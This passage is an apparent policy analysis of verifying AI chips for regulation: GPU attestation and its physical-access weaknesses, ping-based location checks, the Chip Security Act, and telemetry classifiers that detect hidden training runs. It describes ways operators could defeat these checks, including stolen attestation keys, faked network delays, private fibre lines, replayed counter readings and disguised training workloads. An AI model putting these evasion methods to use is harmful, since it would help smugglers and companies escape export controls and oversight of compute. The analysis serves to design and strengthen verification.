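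The Nvidia driver runs inside this virtual machine and establishes a secret session key with the GPU's firmware. Programs may use the GPU only after attestation succeeds. Because the GPU cannot read the virtual machine's protected memory, it exchanges data with the virtual machine through an area of ordinary memory. Anyone who controls the server can read that area, but the data in it is encrypted.

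*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the evidence a remote verifier receives on an Intel server. The CPU signs a report on the software that the virtual machine contained at launch, and the GPU signs a report on itself. The verifier needs both because the GPU's report alone could come from a chip whose driver and training program the operator had modified.

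This dependence is awkward for a safety control. Any flaw in the CPU's TEE can undermine the GPU's protection, and Gu and colleagues cite many studies that found flaws in both Intel's and AMD's TEEs. They also point out that the virtual machine has full privileges to configure the GPU. In the cloud, the virtual machine belongs to the customer the system is meant to protect, but under a safety control it belongs to the company being checked. The regulator would therefore have to approve everything loaded into the virtual machine and make sure that the company's engineers cannot log in afterwards and change it.

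The number of GPUs that Nvidia can protect as one group has grown since 2023. Nvidia added a mode to its eight-GPU Hopper servers in which attestation covers all eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them, but traffic between the GPUs is unencrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100's memory is also unencrypted, and that the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both the memory and the traffic. For the current generation, Rubin, Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single protected domain covering a whole rack.

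| System | Largest protected group | Traffic between the GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100, original mode | 1 GPU | None |
| Hopper eight-GPU server | 8 GPUs and 4 switches | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell eight-GPU server | 8 GPUs | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Inside the protected domain |

On 21 October 2026 Nvidia also extended confidential computing support to Grace Blackwell NVL72 racks and eight-GPU Rubin servers, according to Sina's Chinese-language report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). Google Cloud is extending its support to machines with a later version of the Grace Blackwell rack. Ansari's survey of April 2026 described GPU confidential computing as confined to single chips, a limitation these products no longer have.

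Training on 10,000 GPUs takes about 139 racks of 72, so the verifier has to combine the evidence from all of them and also check the network between them. Attesting even one rack is new work. The programme of CC Summit (2026), a June conference on confidential computing, describes a talk on the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one trusted system. One component with outdated firmware invalidates the claim for the whole group, so large systems need a rule for replacing a faulty part during a run that may last months.

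Speed is less of an obstacle. Nvidia reports that Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing reach up to 98% of their normal performance when running finished models. This is a best case, because encryption causes a larger slowdown for small tasks and for work that moves a lot of data between CPU and GPU. The figure also does not cover training. But if the slowdown for training is similar, a regulator could require the protected mode without making the chips much slower.

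Nvidia's October announcement also introduced Confidential Bare Metal, for customers who rent a whole physical server and run software on it directly, without a virtual machine. An AI company can place its model on someone else's servers, manage the software itself and verify the environment, without having to trust the owner of the building. This is valuable to a company worried about theft of its model, which is the kind of customer these products serve. A regulator, however, would need to check the claims of the company that has full control of the software. The same signed reports could help, but only if the regulator chose the approved software and received the reports directly.

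### Physical access and the vendors' replies

TEE.fail, published in October 2025 by researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, showed that someone with physical access to a server could obtain attestation keys using equipment costing under $1,000. This also undermined the attestation of Nvidia GPUs.

Intel and AMD did not dispute that the attack works, but both said that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, meaning that they never undertook to stop them. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) restates the company's earlier position and names several generations of server processors, including the Xeon 6. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reported AMD's response. Customers should therefore not expect a fix, and a compromised machine still meets its specification.

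The position is defensible for the cloud market, where providers guard their server rooms and most attackers that customers worry about have only network access.

The operator of servers under a safety control has unsupervised access to them. The equipment needed to steal an attestation key costs about a thirtieth as much as one H100, though skilled labour adds to this. With a working key, the operator can run AI jobs outside the protected environment while the regulator receives reports that describe them as protected. The fixed cost F in the earlier break-even formula is low, and the cost per chip depends on how many machines each stolen identity can cover.

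Nvidia's threat model does not fill the gap. Nertney and Mandakolathur put basic physical attacks in scope and sophisticated ones out of scope. But the CPU maker protects the confidential virtual machine's memory, so a buyer gets the weaker of the two vendors' promises. A verifier who reads only the GPU vendor's documents will overestimate what the whole server can withstand.

Secure boot is also vulnerable to an owner who can physically tamper with the chip. Petrie and Aarne caution that it does not completely resist such attacks, and that a chip without suitable protection can accept unsigned firmware. If the CPU's evidence fails, a verifier therefore cannot assume that the GPU's evidence is still sound.

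A regulator can limit the damage by registering the identity of every server and investigating if the same identity appears in two places at once. This makes it harder to use one stolen key on many machines, but it does not detect an operator who uses the key on only one machine, in place of the original. The regulator can also keep declared servers under seals and cameras, so that an operator cannot open one unnoticed. Refusing all affected processors would be simpler, but Intel's list of them included its newest server generation at the time.

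Ansari judges that the gap between commercial attestation and attestation that would resist a state with physical access is substantial but narrowing. The growth in protected groups from one GPU to 72 supports the claim that the gap is narrowing in scale. There is less sign of progress on physical attacks, because the CPU makers have explained why they do not promise protection and have not offered any. Remote attestation therefore also needs physical protection or inspections when the owner has a strong motive to defeat it.

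An owner can also refuse to answer. Nvidia and Gu et al. both exclude denial-of-service attacks, since whoever controls the server can always disconnect the GPU. A cloud customer will notice that the service has stopped and complain, but a regulator sees only a missing report, which a broken chip would also cause. If 1% of a company's 10,000 chips are out of order at any time, 100 missing reports look normal. The regulator needs a rule for missing reports, such as inspecting a random sample of the chips that the company says are broken.

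### What a valid report leaves open

If every link holds and the regulator receives a valid report, it knows which firmware and software a certain chip has loaded. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that attestation verifies where a workload came from and that it is isolated, but does not reveal how the workload uses the chip. They also report that the H100 has no sealed log of its activity.

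The same approved driver and training library can be used to train a weather model or a model that helps with cyberattacks. The two runs differ in their data, settings and length, which the GPU's hashes do not cover. Nvidia states that confidential computing does not certify a workload. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes containers, which are packages of software that each run inside a small confidential virtual machine. It adds that these containers do not protect against flaws in the application or secure the network and storage outside the protected area. An approved program with a flaw can therefore do something its reviewers never intended while its hash remains correct.

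A verifier can extend the chain to more of the software. Petrie and Aarne say the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are developing ways to use CPU TEEs to produce a credible record of how a developer trained a model. Such a record could include hashes of the training program and data. The same approach can show that a guardrail program was loaded, although linking the guardrail to a particular answer takes further steps.

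Measuring more of the software makes the evidence more informative but harder to manage. Chipmakers release firmware a few times a year, so a regulator can examine each version. Researchers at an AI company may change their training code many times a day, and requiring approval for every change would stop their work. If the regulator instead approves a general program that reads its instructions from a file, the company can work normally, but the regulator learns little from the program's hash about what it will do. A sensible compromise is to approve a small program that measures or records the work, and not require approval for the rest of the software. The approved program must be able to observe the chip without other software falsifying what it observes.

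Confidential computing can make such observation harder. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Nvidia turns off the GPU's performance counters in the full protected mode because an attacker could use them to infer what a customer is computing. A regulator might want the counters for the same reason. The current product therefore offers either a protected mode that gives trustworthy evidence about the firmware with the counters off, or a development mode that keeps the counters on but that Nvidia did not design for production use. A safety control would need a third mode, in which only approved measuring software can read the counters and the operator cannot alter the results.

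A report also covers only the chip that signs it. The company could train part of a model on attested GPUs, then copy the unfinished model to other machines and continue there. It could also keep some compliant servers for the regulator and do its sensitive work elsewhere. For example, a company with 10,000 declared chips and 2,000 undeclared ones can send 10,000 valid, accurate reports that don't reveal the other 2,000 chips. The regulator can detect this only if it knows from other sources, such as sales records or inspections, how many chips the company has.

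## Checking where a chip is

A signed report identifies a chip and its software, but the chip could have sent it from anywhere. In the smuggling case that CNAS described, the 2,400 chips bought for a Malaysian data centre would also have passed attestation in China. An exporter needs evidence of location to tell whether a customer has moved its chips.

GPS is poor evidence of where a chip is. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that satellite signals often cannot get through data centre walls. A GPS receiver also works out its position from radio signals that somebody nearby can imitate. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Brass and Aarne (2024) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, mentions a demonstration of this attack that cost about $200.

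Internet addresses are no more reliable. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, which need a US licence for export to China, at internet addresses that appeared to be Chinese. But Lava cautioned, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*, that the traffic might have passed through China while the hardware was elsewhere. A smuggler would want chips in China to appear to be in another country, such as Malaysia.

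### Timing a signed reply

Delay-based location verification, or ping-based verification, relies on the speed of light instead. The verifier sets up landmark servers, which are ordinary servers at known places. A landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a timer. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the landmark stops the timer when the reply arrives. If the signature is valid, the chip can be no farther away than a signal could have travelled in that time:

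distance ≤ speed × (round trip − processing time) / 2

The processing time is how long the chip takes to sign the number, and the formula divides by two because the signal travels in both directions. Suppose the reply arrives after 12 milliseconds (ms) and signing takes 2 ms of that. The signal travelled for 10 ms, or 5 ms each way. Light covers 300,000 km a second in a vacuum, so the chip is at most 1,500 km from the landmark. Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, so the limit there is about 1,000 km.

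If the verifier subtracts 2 ms for signing but the operator's chip can sign in 1 ms, the chip could be 150 km farther away than calculated. It is safer to subtract only the shortest time in which that model of chip could sign. Only the landmark needs an accurate clock, so the operator gains nothing by changing the time on its own machines.

The method can prove that a chip is near a landmark, but not that it is far from one. An operator can add delay by holding back the reply, but removing delay is much harder, because no signal travels faster than light and the chip cannot sign a random number before receiving it. A reply that takes 60 ms may come from a chip 9,000 km away, or from one in the next room whose operator delayed the reply.

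A timed reply can prove that a chip is outside China only indirectly, by showing that it is close to a landmark in, say, Malaysia, and that the area it could be in contains no Chinese territory. A regulator should therefore write the rule to treat any chip without such proof as unaccounted for, so that a smuggler gains nothing by adding delay.

The proof also depends on the signing key staying inside the chip, because a small computer beside the landmark could use a copied key to reply for a chip in another country.

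### Choosing a speed

IAPS uses the speed of light in fibre because most long-distance internet traffic travels through fibre. In its example, a Japanese company buys an export-controlled chip, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The company either installs the chip in Tokyo or resells it to a Chinese company that installs it in Shanghai. The table gives IAPS's network measurements as round trips and adds the limits at the full speed of light.

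| Location of the chip | Round trip to Osaka | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 9.33 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km |
| Shanghai | 48.48 ms | 4,848 km | 7,272 km |

At fibre speed, the Tokyo chip passes, because IAPS considers it implausible that a chip within 933 km of Osaka is in China. Part of North Korea is also within that distance, but IAPS thinks the country's internet connections are too poor for such a fast reply. The Shanghai chip fails, which means only that the regulator cannot rule out that it is in China and should investigate.

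If the calculation assumes that signals travel at light speed, the Tokyo chip fails as well, because Shanghai is only about 1,360 km from Osaka. Still, this stricter calculation is the only one that no operator can beat, because radio and laser links can carry signals faster than fibre. IAPS expects that using such links would take a lot of effort and that converting the signal at each end would lose some of the time gained. It also experimented with real network delays and found that chips located where their operators say they are would often fail the light-speed test, perhaps more than half the time.

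Checks that treat delay as a measure of distance would fail because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. IAPS traced data that travelled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, which are 7,500 km apart. It also found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took 356 ms on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul.

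A verifier can reduce these failures by placing landmarks closer to the chips. If the round trip between a landmark in Tokyo and a chip took 2 ms, the chip would have to be within 300 km even if the signals traveled at light speed, which rules out China. The verifier can also repeat the challenge many times and keep the shortest result, because congestion can only lengthen a round trip.

The precision a check needs depends on how far the approved site is from forbidden territory. Kuala Lumpur is almost 1,900 km from Hainan, the nearest large Chinese island, so a reply to a local landmark within 12 ms of round-trip travel time would rule out Hainan even if the signals moved at light speed. IAPS also considers a chip registered in Gdansk, Poland, that its owner has moved about 100 km to the Russian territory of Kaliningrad. A landmark in Gdansk would need a reply within about 0.67 ms of travel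 time to rule out Kaliningrad on the same assumption, so a 1 ms error in the processing time would spoil the test. Delay-based checks are therefore well suited to a data centre in Malaysia but may be useless near a border.

### Ways to fake a location

Many systems for locating computers estimate the most likely position from typical network delays, without calculating a strict maximum distance. An operator can mislead them by adding delay. IAPS cites a 2010 study by Gill and colleagues in which such attacks moved the apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. IAPS suggests setting a fixed time limit, so that a chip never passes the check with a slow reply.

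An operator can also shorten delays by leasing a private fibre line, which avoids congestion and detours. IAPS estimates that a line from Kaliningrad to Gdansk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which the owner of many AI chips could afford. A verifier that allows several milliseconds for normal internet delays might then accept a chip in Kaliningrad as being in Poland. Signals on a private line still can't travel faster than light does in fibre, so the line wouldn't help a chip in China pass as one in Kuala Lumpur if the verifier has set the time limit correctly.

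Attackers can also target the landmarks. IAPS describes research by Jiang and colleagues (2021) in which an attacker who manipulated a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated location by about 700 km. A strict distance limit doesn't protect against a landmark that reports a false arrival time for the reply. The verifier can reduce this risk by requiring fast replies to at least two landmarks with different owners, and by keeping landmarks out of countries whose governments might seize them.

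Stealing the chip's key remains the most serious attack, because it works over any distance. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware, so there would be no stored key to steal. In small tests, their prototype was up to 100% accurate at recognising GPUs it had already measured. To replace keys, the method would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands of nearly identical chips, even after years of use and with some owners trying to imitate another chip's fingerprint.

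The designer must also choose which layer signs the reply. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University compared the options in *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. According to the summary in *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critical commentary by Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, signing in software would be cheapest but least secure, while signing in new hardware would be most secure but could not cover chips already in use. CSET recommended firmware as a compromise.

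Dalton objects that this would open a network path into the chip's trusted execution environment and expose the data it protects. The objection is partly right, because new firmware that handles outside messages may contain flaws. But Nvidia's chips already answer random challenges during attestation, and their signed reports already leave through the driver and the network. A location check that reused this exchange would add little that an attacker could exploit, while a new permanent connection to the chip would add more. Dalton also warns that attackers could disable the landmarks by flooding them with traffic. Even chips at their declared locations would then be unable to prove where they are, so the verifier needs spare landmarks and a grace period.

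### What the checks would cost

Brass and Aarne estimated that at most several dozen landmark servers would be needed to monitor for smuggling worldwide. Each would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At the top of both ranges, 40 servers would cost about $900,000 over three years, which fits their overall estimate of less than $1 million for several years.

Later estimates are higher. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Dalton attributes a range of 39 to 500 servers to CSET. Even $12.5 million is only the price of about 417 H100s at $30,000 each, so server costs are unlikely to decide whether the idea is worthwhile.

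The cost of investigating failed checks could matter more. If a million exported chips report every week and 1% fail to prove their location, officials have 10,000 chips to investigate, although many will be in the same few buildings. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) estimated that a bill requiring such checks would create extra work for ten full-time employees at the Commerce Department, at a cost of $12 million over 2026–2031. Those ten people would also have to write the rules and process licence applications, so the department would probably depend on chipmakers to investigate most of the failures.

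Engineers have already made the basic method work on H100s. According to Transformer, a demonstration used the chips' existing ability to prove their identity and rented its landmarks from Google's cloud service, which suggests that a verifier may not need to build its own network. Companies also use timed replies to check which country their data is stored in. Scott Best, of the chip company Rambus, thinks the problem of authenticating the replies can be solved, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. Alphabet reportedly uses something similar to track its own AI chips across its data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

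These examples are good evidence that the method is practical but weaker evidence that it is secure, because Alphabet owns the chips and data centres and wants the checks to succeed, whereas a smuggler would try to defeat them.

### Inspections and video

A regulator can also send inspectors to the site. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, considers this effective but too expensive for routine use, and recommends it for high-risk exports. Video inspections, in which an auditor directs an employee to walk through the data centre with a camera, cost less, but the operator can stage the scene or use AI to generate a false video feed.

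Smugglers have allegedly fooled inspectors in person as well. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* describes a US case involving $510 million worth of servers, in which prosecutors say the smugglers showed inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers. Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to allow in-person inspections, but often leaves them to local salespeople, who have an incentive to keep selling. Prosecutors have also accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers.

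An inspector who asks each chip to sign a random number would not have to trust the label, because a dummy server has no genuine key and would fail the test. The chips could still leave the building the day after the visit, as they did in the Malaysian case. Timing the chips' replies would help detect this, because the verifier can repeat the check every week at almost no cost. But timing cannot locate chips that are switched off in a warehouse or shipping container. Avellar therefore suggests using timing checks first and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

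In a more formal comparison, CSET researchers judged whether physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and automatic geolocation were each verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published by CSET, Feldgoise told Tavenner (2026) that only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria.

They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips those two methods would probably detect for their cost. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario. Because the assumptions varied so widely, the result is unlikely to depend on one bad guess, such as the price of a site visit. But no government has yet required ping-based checks, so there is no evidence of how often real smugglers would defeat them, and a simulation cannot provide it.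 Feldgoise also acknowledged that the method has serious limitations and recommended physical inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

Both methods would mainly give investigators leads. If the Malaysian buyer's chips had been checked weekly, the exporter could have learned within about a week that 2,400 of them had stopped proving their location. By then the chips might already have been in China, where US officials could not seize them, but the exporter could still have refused the buyer's next order and reported the reseller.

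### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already offers software that customers can install to verify the location, authenticity and operating condition of its GPUs. The company announced the tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 for customers who want to monitor their chips across several data centres.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States, those that specialise in AI computing ("neoclouds"), to use the tool. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and will provide evidence for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia also said it would check customers' sites after delivery.

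Fleet Intelligence cannot identify smuggled chips by itself. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* cites a TechCrunch report that the software sends no data directly to Nvidia. A smuggler can also leave the software off the chips they want to hide. To find those chips, someone has to compare the customer's reports with sales records and ask about every difference.

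The requirement could still help with an established cloud provider, which has a business to protect and can expect an audit, but it would be less effective against a shell company that plans to disappear. On the day of Nvidia's announcement, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said that servers with Blackwell chips reportedly found in Shanghai were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. Tracking software would have helped in such a case only if the customer had installed it and someone had acted when its reports changed or stopped.

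### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon require some form of location check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that eight House members from both parties introduced their version on 15 May. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026).

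The original bill gave the government 180 days after enactment to put the requirement into effect. In June, Huizenga (2026) offered a revised text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, for the House version of the annual defence bill. The revision would require the Commerce Department to report to Congress on possible mechanisms within 210 days, propose rules within 270 days and issue final rules within a year. Exporters would then have to protect advanced data-centre chips bound for other countries, using a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them.

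Under the June text, the mechanism could be:

- regular on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- regular statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that the department considers reliable;
- ping-based location verification with a trusted landmark server and secure software or firmware;
- another method, or a combination, that can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chips.

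The "attestations" in the text's second option are statements by a company, not signed by the chips. A US-headquartered company making them must certify that it or its subsidiaries keep continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. This is reasonable for a large American cloud company that runs its own data centres abroad, but much less so for a reseller whose chips are in someone else's building.

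The department could not use the June text to require physical hardware changes for location checks, or a mechanism that might hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch. These limits allow current chips to be covered quickly, but they also prevent the department from requiring stronger hardware to protect the signing key. The department could waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they unduly burden American competitiveness, and it would have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice.

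The final rule could require exporters to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still in a permitted place. This suits delay-based checks, which can never prove that a chip is in China. The reporting duty is optional, which is a weakness because the check has little value if nobody investigates the chips that fail. The June text also requires later assessments to estimate the cost of circumventing the mechanisms at scale.

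The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). In a July 2025 letter, the association and other industry groups had asked for a full review of technical feasibility before Congress legislated.

Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and cosponsor of the bill, gave a different account of Nvidia's position. He told *MIT Technology Review* in November 2026 that when the idea came up in private technical discussions, the company's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this. Infobae adds that Foster did not ask why the company had not adopted such tracking voluntarily.

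Foster supports the bill, so his recollection is not independent evidence, but it is plausible. The H100 demonstration had already shown that the basic exchange works, and Nvidia made its own location software compulsory for some customers less than three weeks later. The industry's objection is stronger if "untested" means that the system's security and reliability have not been tested on a global scale. Nvidia might be able to build the system without knowing how many chips in permitted locations would fail the check, or how long the keys would stay secret.

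The journalist Maggie Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that the last of the congressional leaders whose approval the bill needed had agreed to include it in the final defence package, with minimal changes. Congress still had to pass the package, though it has passed the annual defence bill every year for the past half century. The leaders had not yet released the final text, so the eventual law may differ in its details from the June version.

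Eastland describes the Act as requiring a mechanism for either location tracking or inventory monitoring. If the final text accepts inventory software alone, exporters may be able to comply with a tool such as Fleet Intelligence. CSET concluded that inventory tools do not meet its security standard, so the law could require a check that a determined smuggler can easily avoid.

Even a secure location check would not show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be running services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would give the same timed reply in both cases. In November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. To enforce it, officials also need to know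 who the cloud provider's customers are and, for large jobs, what the chips are computing.

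## Recognising what a chip is computing

A chip can run approved firmware in an approved building and still be training a model that the rules forbid, so a verifier needs evidence about the job itself. Workload classification means using telemetry (measurements of a chip's activity, such as power draw, temperature and memory use) to infer what kind of job the chip is running. Most of the research is on distinguishing training from inference, the use of a finished model, because many proposed rules would restrict large training runs but not inference.

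Good evidence of this kind could also change export policy. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if regulators could see how buyers used their chips, they might not need to keep the chips out of as many countries. But a government might need extremely reliable evidence before relaxing its controls.

### The traces of a training step

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In inference, tokens pass through the model's layers in a forward pass. A training step adds a backward pass, which works out how each of the model's parameters contributed to its errors, and an optimizer update, which adjusts the parameters. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses the standard estimate that the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a million tokens therefore takes about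 three times as much computation and energy as running the model on them.

They argue that no disguise can remove the extra energy use of training. An operator can spread it over time or do less training, but cannot update the model without it. This is true but of limited use to the verifier, who usually doesn't know how many tokens the chip has processed. A chip that runs a model on three million customer tokens uses about as much energy as one that trains the model on one million.

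The energy needed for each operation also varies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports an almost 25-fold range on an Nvidia A100, due mostly to the number format. It also calculates how much hidden work a perfect power meter could fail to rule out when the verifier knows the declared work and its format. The worst case was 116% of the chip's capacity, which exceeds 100% because hidden work can use a format in which the chip runs twice as fast. This limit is deliberately pessimistic, but a schedule constructed in the paper still hid at least 41%. The limit fell to about 6% when the verifier could re-run the declared work and the operator accepted further restrictions. Total energy is therefore weak evidence by itself, and some designs would have a separate processor count the operations instead.

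A verifier can learn more from how the power draw changes over time. The forward and backward passes keep the arithmetic circuits busy, so power stays fairly steady. During the optimizer update, the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory, and power drops briefly before the next step begins. When many chips train one model together, they also pause to exchange results, so their power falls and rises together about once a second.

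Inference has two phases. Reading a prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, much like the forward pass in training, while generating an answer depends more on memory speed. Customers' requests arrive irregularly, which usually obscures any regular pattern in the chip's activity.

A simple threshold cannot separate training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari looked at the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic in 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, and 101 of them fell within the range for training. A classifier has to use changes in the measurements over time. Those measurements can come from three sources, and the verifier has to trust different things for each.

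| Source of evidence | What the verifier measures | What it has to trust | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters on the chip | Power, temperature, memory use and similar readings | The chip, its firmware and the route the readings take | An operator may falsify the readings |
| Timing and memory tests | How fast the chip answers random puzzles | Assumptions about how fast the hardware can answer | They show that a chip is busy, but not what it is doing |
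| External power probe | The current in the chip's supply cable | The probe and whatever protects it from tampering | Someone has to install and guard equipment at every site |

### Nine counters on the chip

Nvidia's GPUs already report basic telemetry through a software library called NVML. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of its counters once a second. These covered how busy the processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the chip's connection to the host computer. The counters don't reveal the model or its training data, and reading them doesn't measurably slow the job. Nvidia's detailed profiler can provide more information, but a monitoring system that used it increased running times by 1,200% to 5,300%.

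The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, totalling about 117 GPU-hours. Of these, 867 were training runs, 421 of them disguised. Another 352 were inference, and the rest included scientific computing, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips. Their classifier is a random forest, in which 400 decision trees vote on whether a 30-second window shows training. It was right 98.2% of the time.

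The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When the researchers trained it on data from eight GPU models and tested it on a ninth, accuracy was above 99% whichever model they held out. A regulator may therefore not need a new classifier whenever Nvidia releases a chip. But classifiers trained on a single consumer GPU were often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips, so the training data has to come from a variety of GPUs.

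Rahman and Tajdari tested how well disguises work by alternating between attacking the classifier and improving it over five rounds. This produced 20 families of disguise. Some made the chip look less busy or use less memory, some imitated other kinds of work, some mixed training with inference, and some divided the work among several GPUs. In the last round, the attacker could also study the classifier and tailor the disguise to it.

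The most useful test measured how often the classifier recognised a family of disguise that had been left out of its examples, as a newly invented one would be. Average accuracy was 95.2%, or 92.2% with the tailored attacks included. The classifier detected 5 of the 20 families less than 90% of the time. It did worst on a tailored attack that trained a small add-on to a model amid a large amount of inference, which it detected only 43% of the time.

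The tailored attacks escaped detection up to 94% of the time, but once the researchers updated the classifier with examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. The advantage therefore goes to whichever side adapted last, so a regulator has good reason to keep its current classifier secret and change it often. This conflicts with the earlier suggestion of publishing a control's design. One compromise is to publish the list of measurements that leave the chip but not the rule for interpreting them.

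### Falsified readings

All these results assume that the operator cannot falsify the counters. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge this, saying that hardware must prevent the operator from disabling the counters, changing their values or sending the monitor invented ones. Without that protection, whoever controls the host computer does not need to disguise a training run, because they can replay readings from a permitted job while the chip trains. The verifier would then be wrong about what the chip was doing, even though the classifier had labelled the replayed readings correctly.

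Making the assumption true would require three protections: a tamper-proof way to read the counters, signed readings tied to a fresh random number, and secure boot for the monitoring software. These resemble the links in the attestation chain and share its weaknesses. A signature protects a reading only after the chip has signed it, so it does not help if the operator has already manipulated the counter.

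An outside meter can partly check a GPU's own power counter. Rahman and Tajdari plugged one desktop computer into a smart plug, ran 49 workloads and compared the plug's readings with the counter's. In ordinary jobs, each extra watt on the counter corresponded to 0.97 watts at the wall. Some of the disguises made the CPU work hard, so the rest of the computer drew 180–230 watts, compared with 68–80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific jobs. A wall meter could therefore reveal some disguises, as well as large falsifications of the counter's readings. It could still miss small falsifications, because even in ordinary jobs the wall power typically differed by 38 watts from the value predicted using the counter.

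### Timing a chip that nobody trusts

Monfared and colleagues assume that both the host computer and the GPU may be under hostile control. Instead of relying on the chip's counters, their verifier sends the chip random puzzles and checks the answers and how long they took, since a chip busy with something else answers more slowly. The researchers used hash puzzles, large matrix multiplications like those in AI models, and long calculations that the chip has to do one step at a time. When a language model ran on the same GPU, the answers took longer, and larger models caused longer delays.

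A memory test showed the clearest difference. The verifier fills 60 GB of an H100's 80 GB of memory with random data, which the operator cannot compress. At unpredictable moments, the verifier asks for a result that depends on data scattered throughout it. If the operator has moved the data to the host's memory to make room for a model, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection, and the answer arrives more than 350 milliseconds late. This delay revealed a model with 72 billion parameters, which did not fit in memory alongside the test data.

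This test had almost no effect on the speed of models that still fit in memory, whereas continuous puzzles slowed them noticeably and used more power. But it takes three quarters of the chip's memory, which few paying customers would accept. It seems best suited to chips that are supposed to be idle, for example under an agreement to pause training. If a chip is allowed to work, a slow answer is only weak evidence of training, because inference also keeps the chip busy.

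The evidence is also preliminary. Monfared and colleagues ran their puzzles alongside inference, not training, and did not measure rates of false alarms or missed detections. Their method can tie an answer to a model of GPU but not to an individual chip, so an idle H100 could answer for a busy one. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, which an operator with 10,000 H100s could easily exploit by keeping a few free to answer puzzles. To prevent this, a verifier would have to test all the declared chips at the same time.

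### A power probe that belongs to the verifier

Another way to avoid trusting the chip is to measure its electricity supply. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a Rogowski coil, a probe that senses the magnetic field produced by a current, around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. The probe took 10 million readings a second, while the chip's own counters update at most tens of times a second.

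The researchers made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work. These covered 17 open-weight language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each doing inference and three kinds of training, as well as 25 types of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on language models that were not in its training data. The optimizer update, with its brief drop in power, was the most recognisable part of training.

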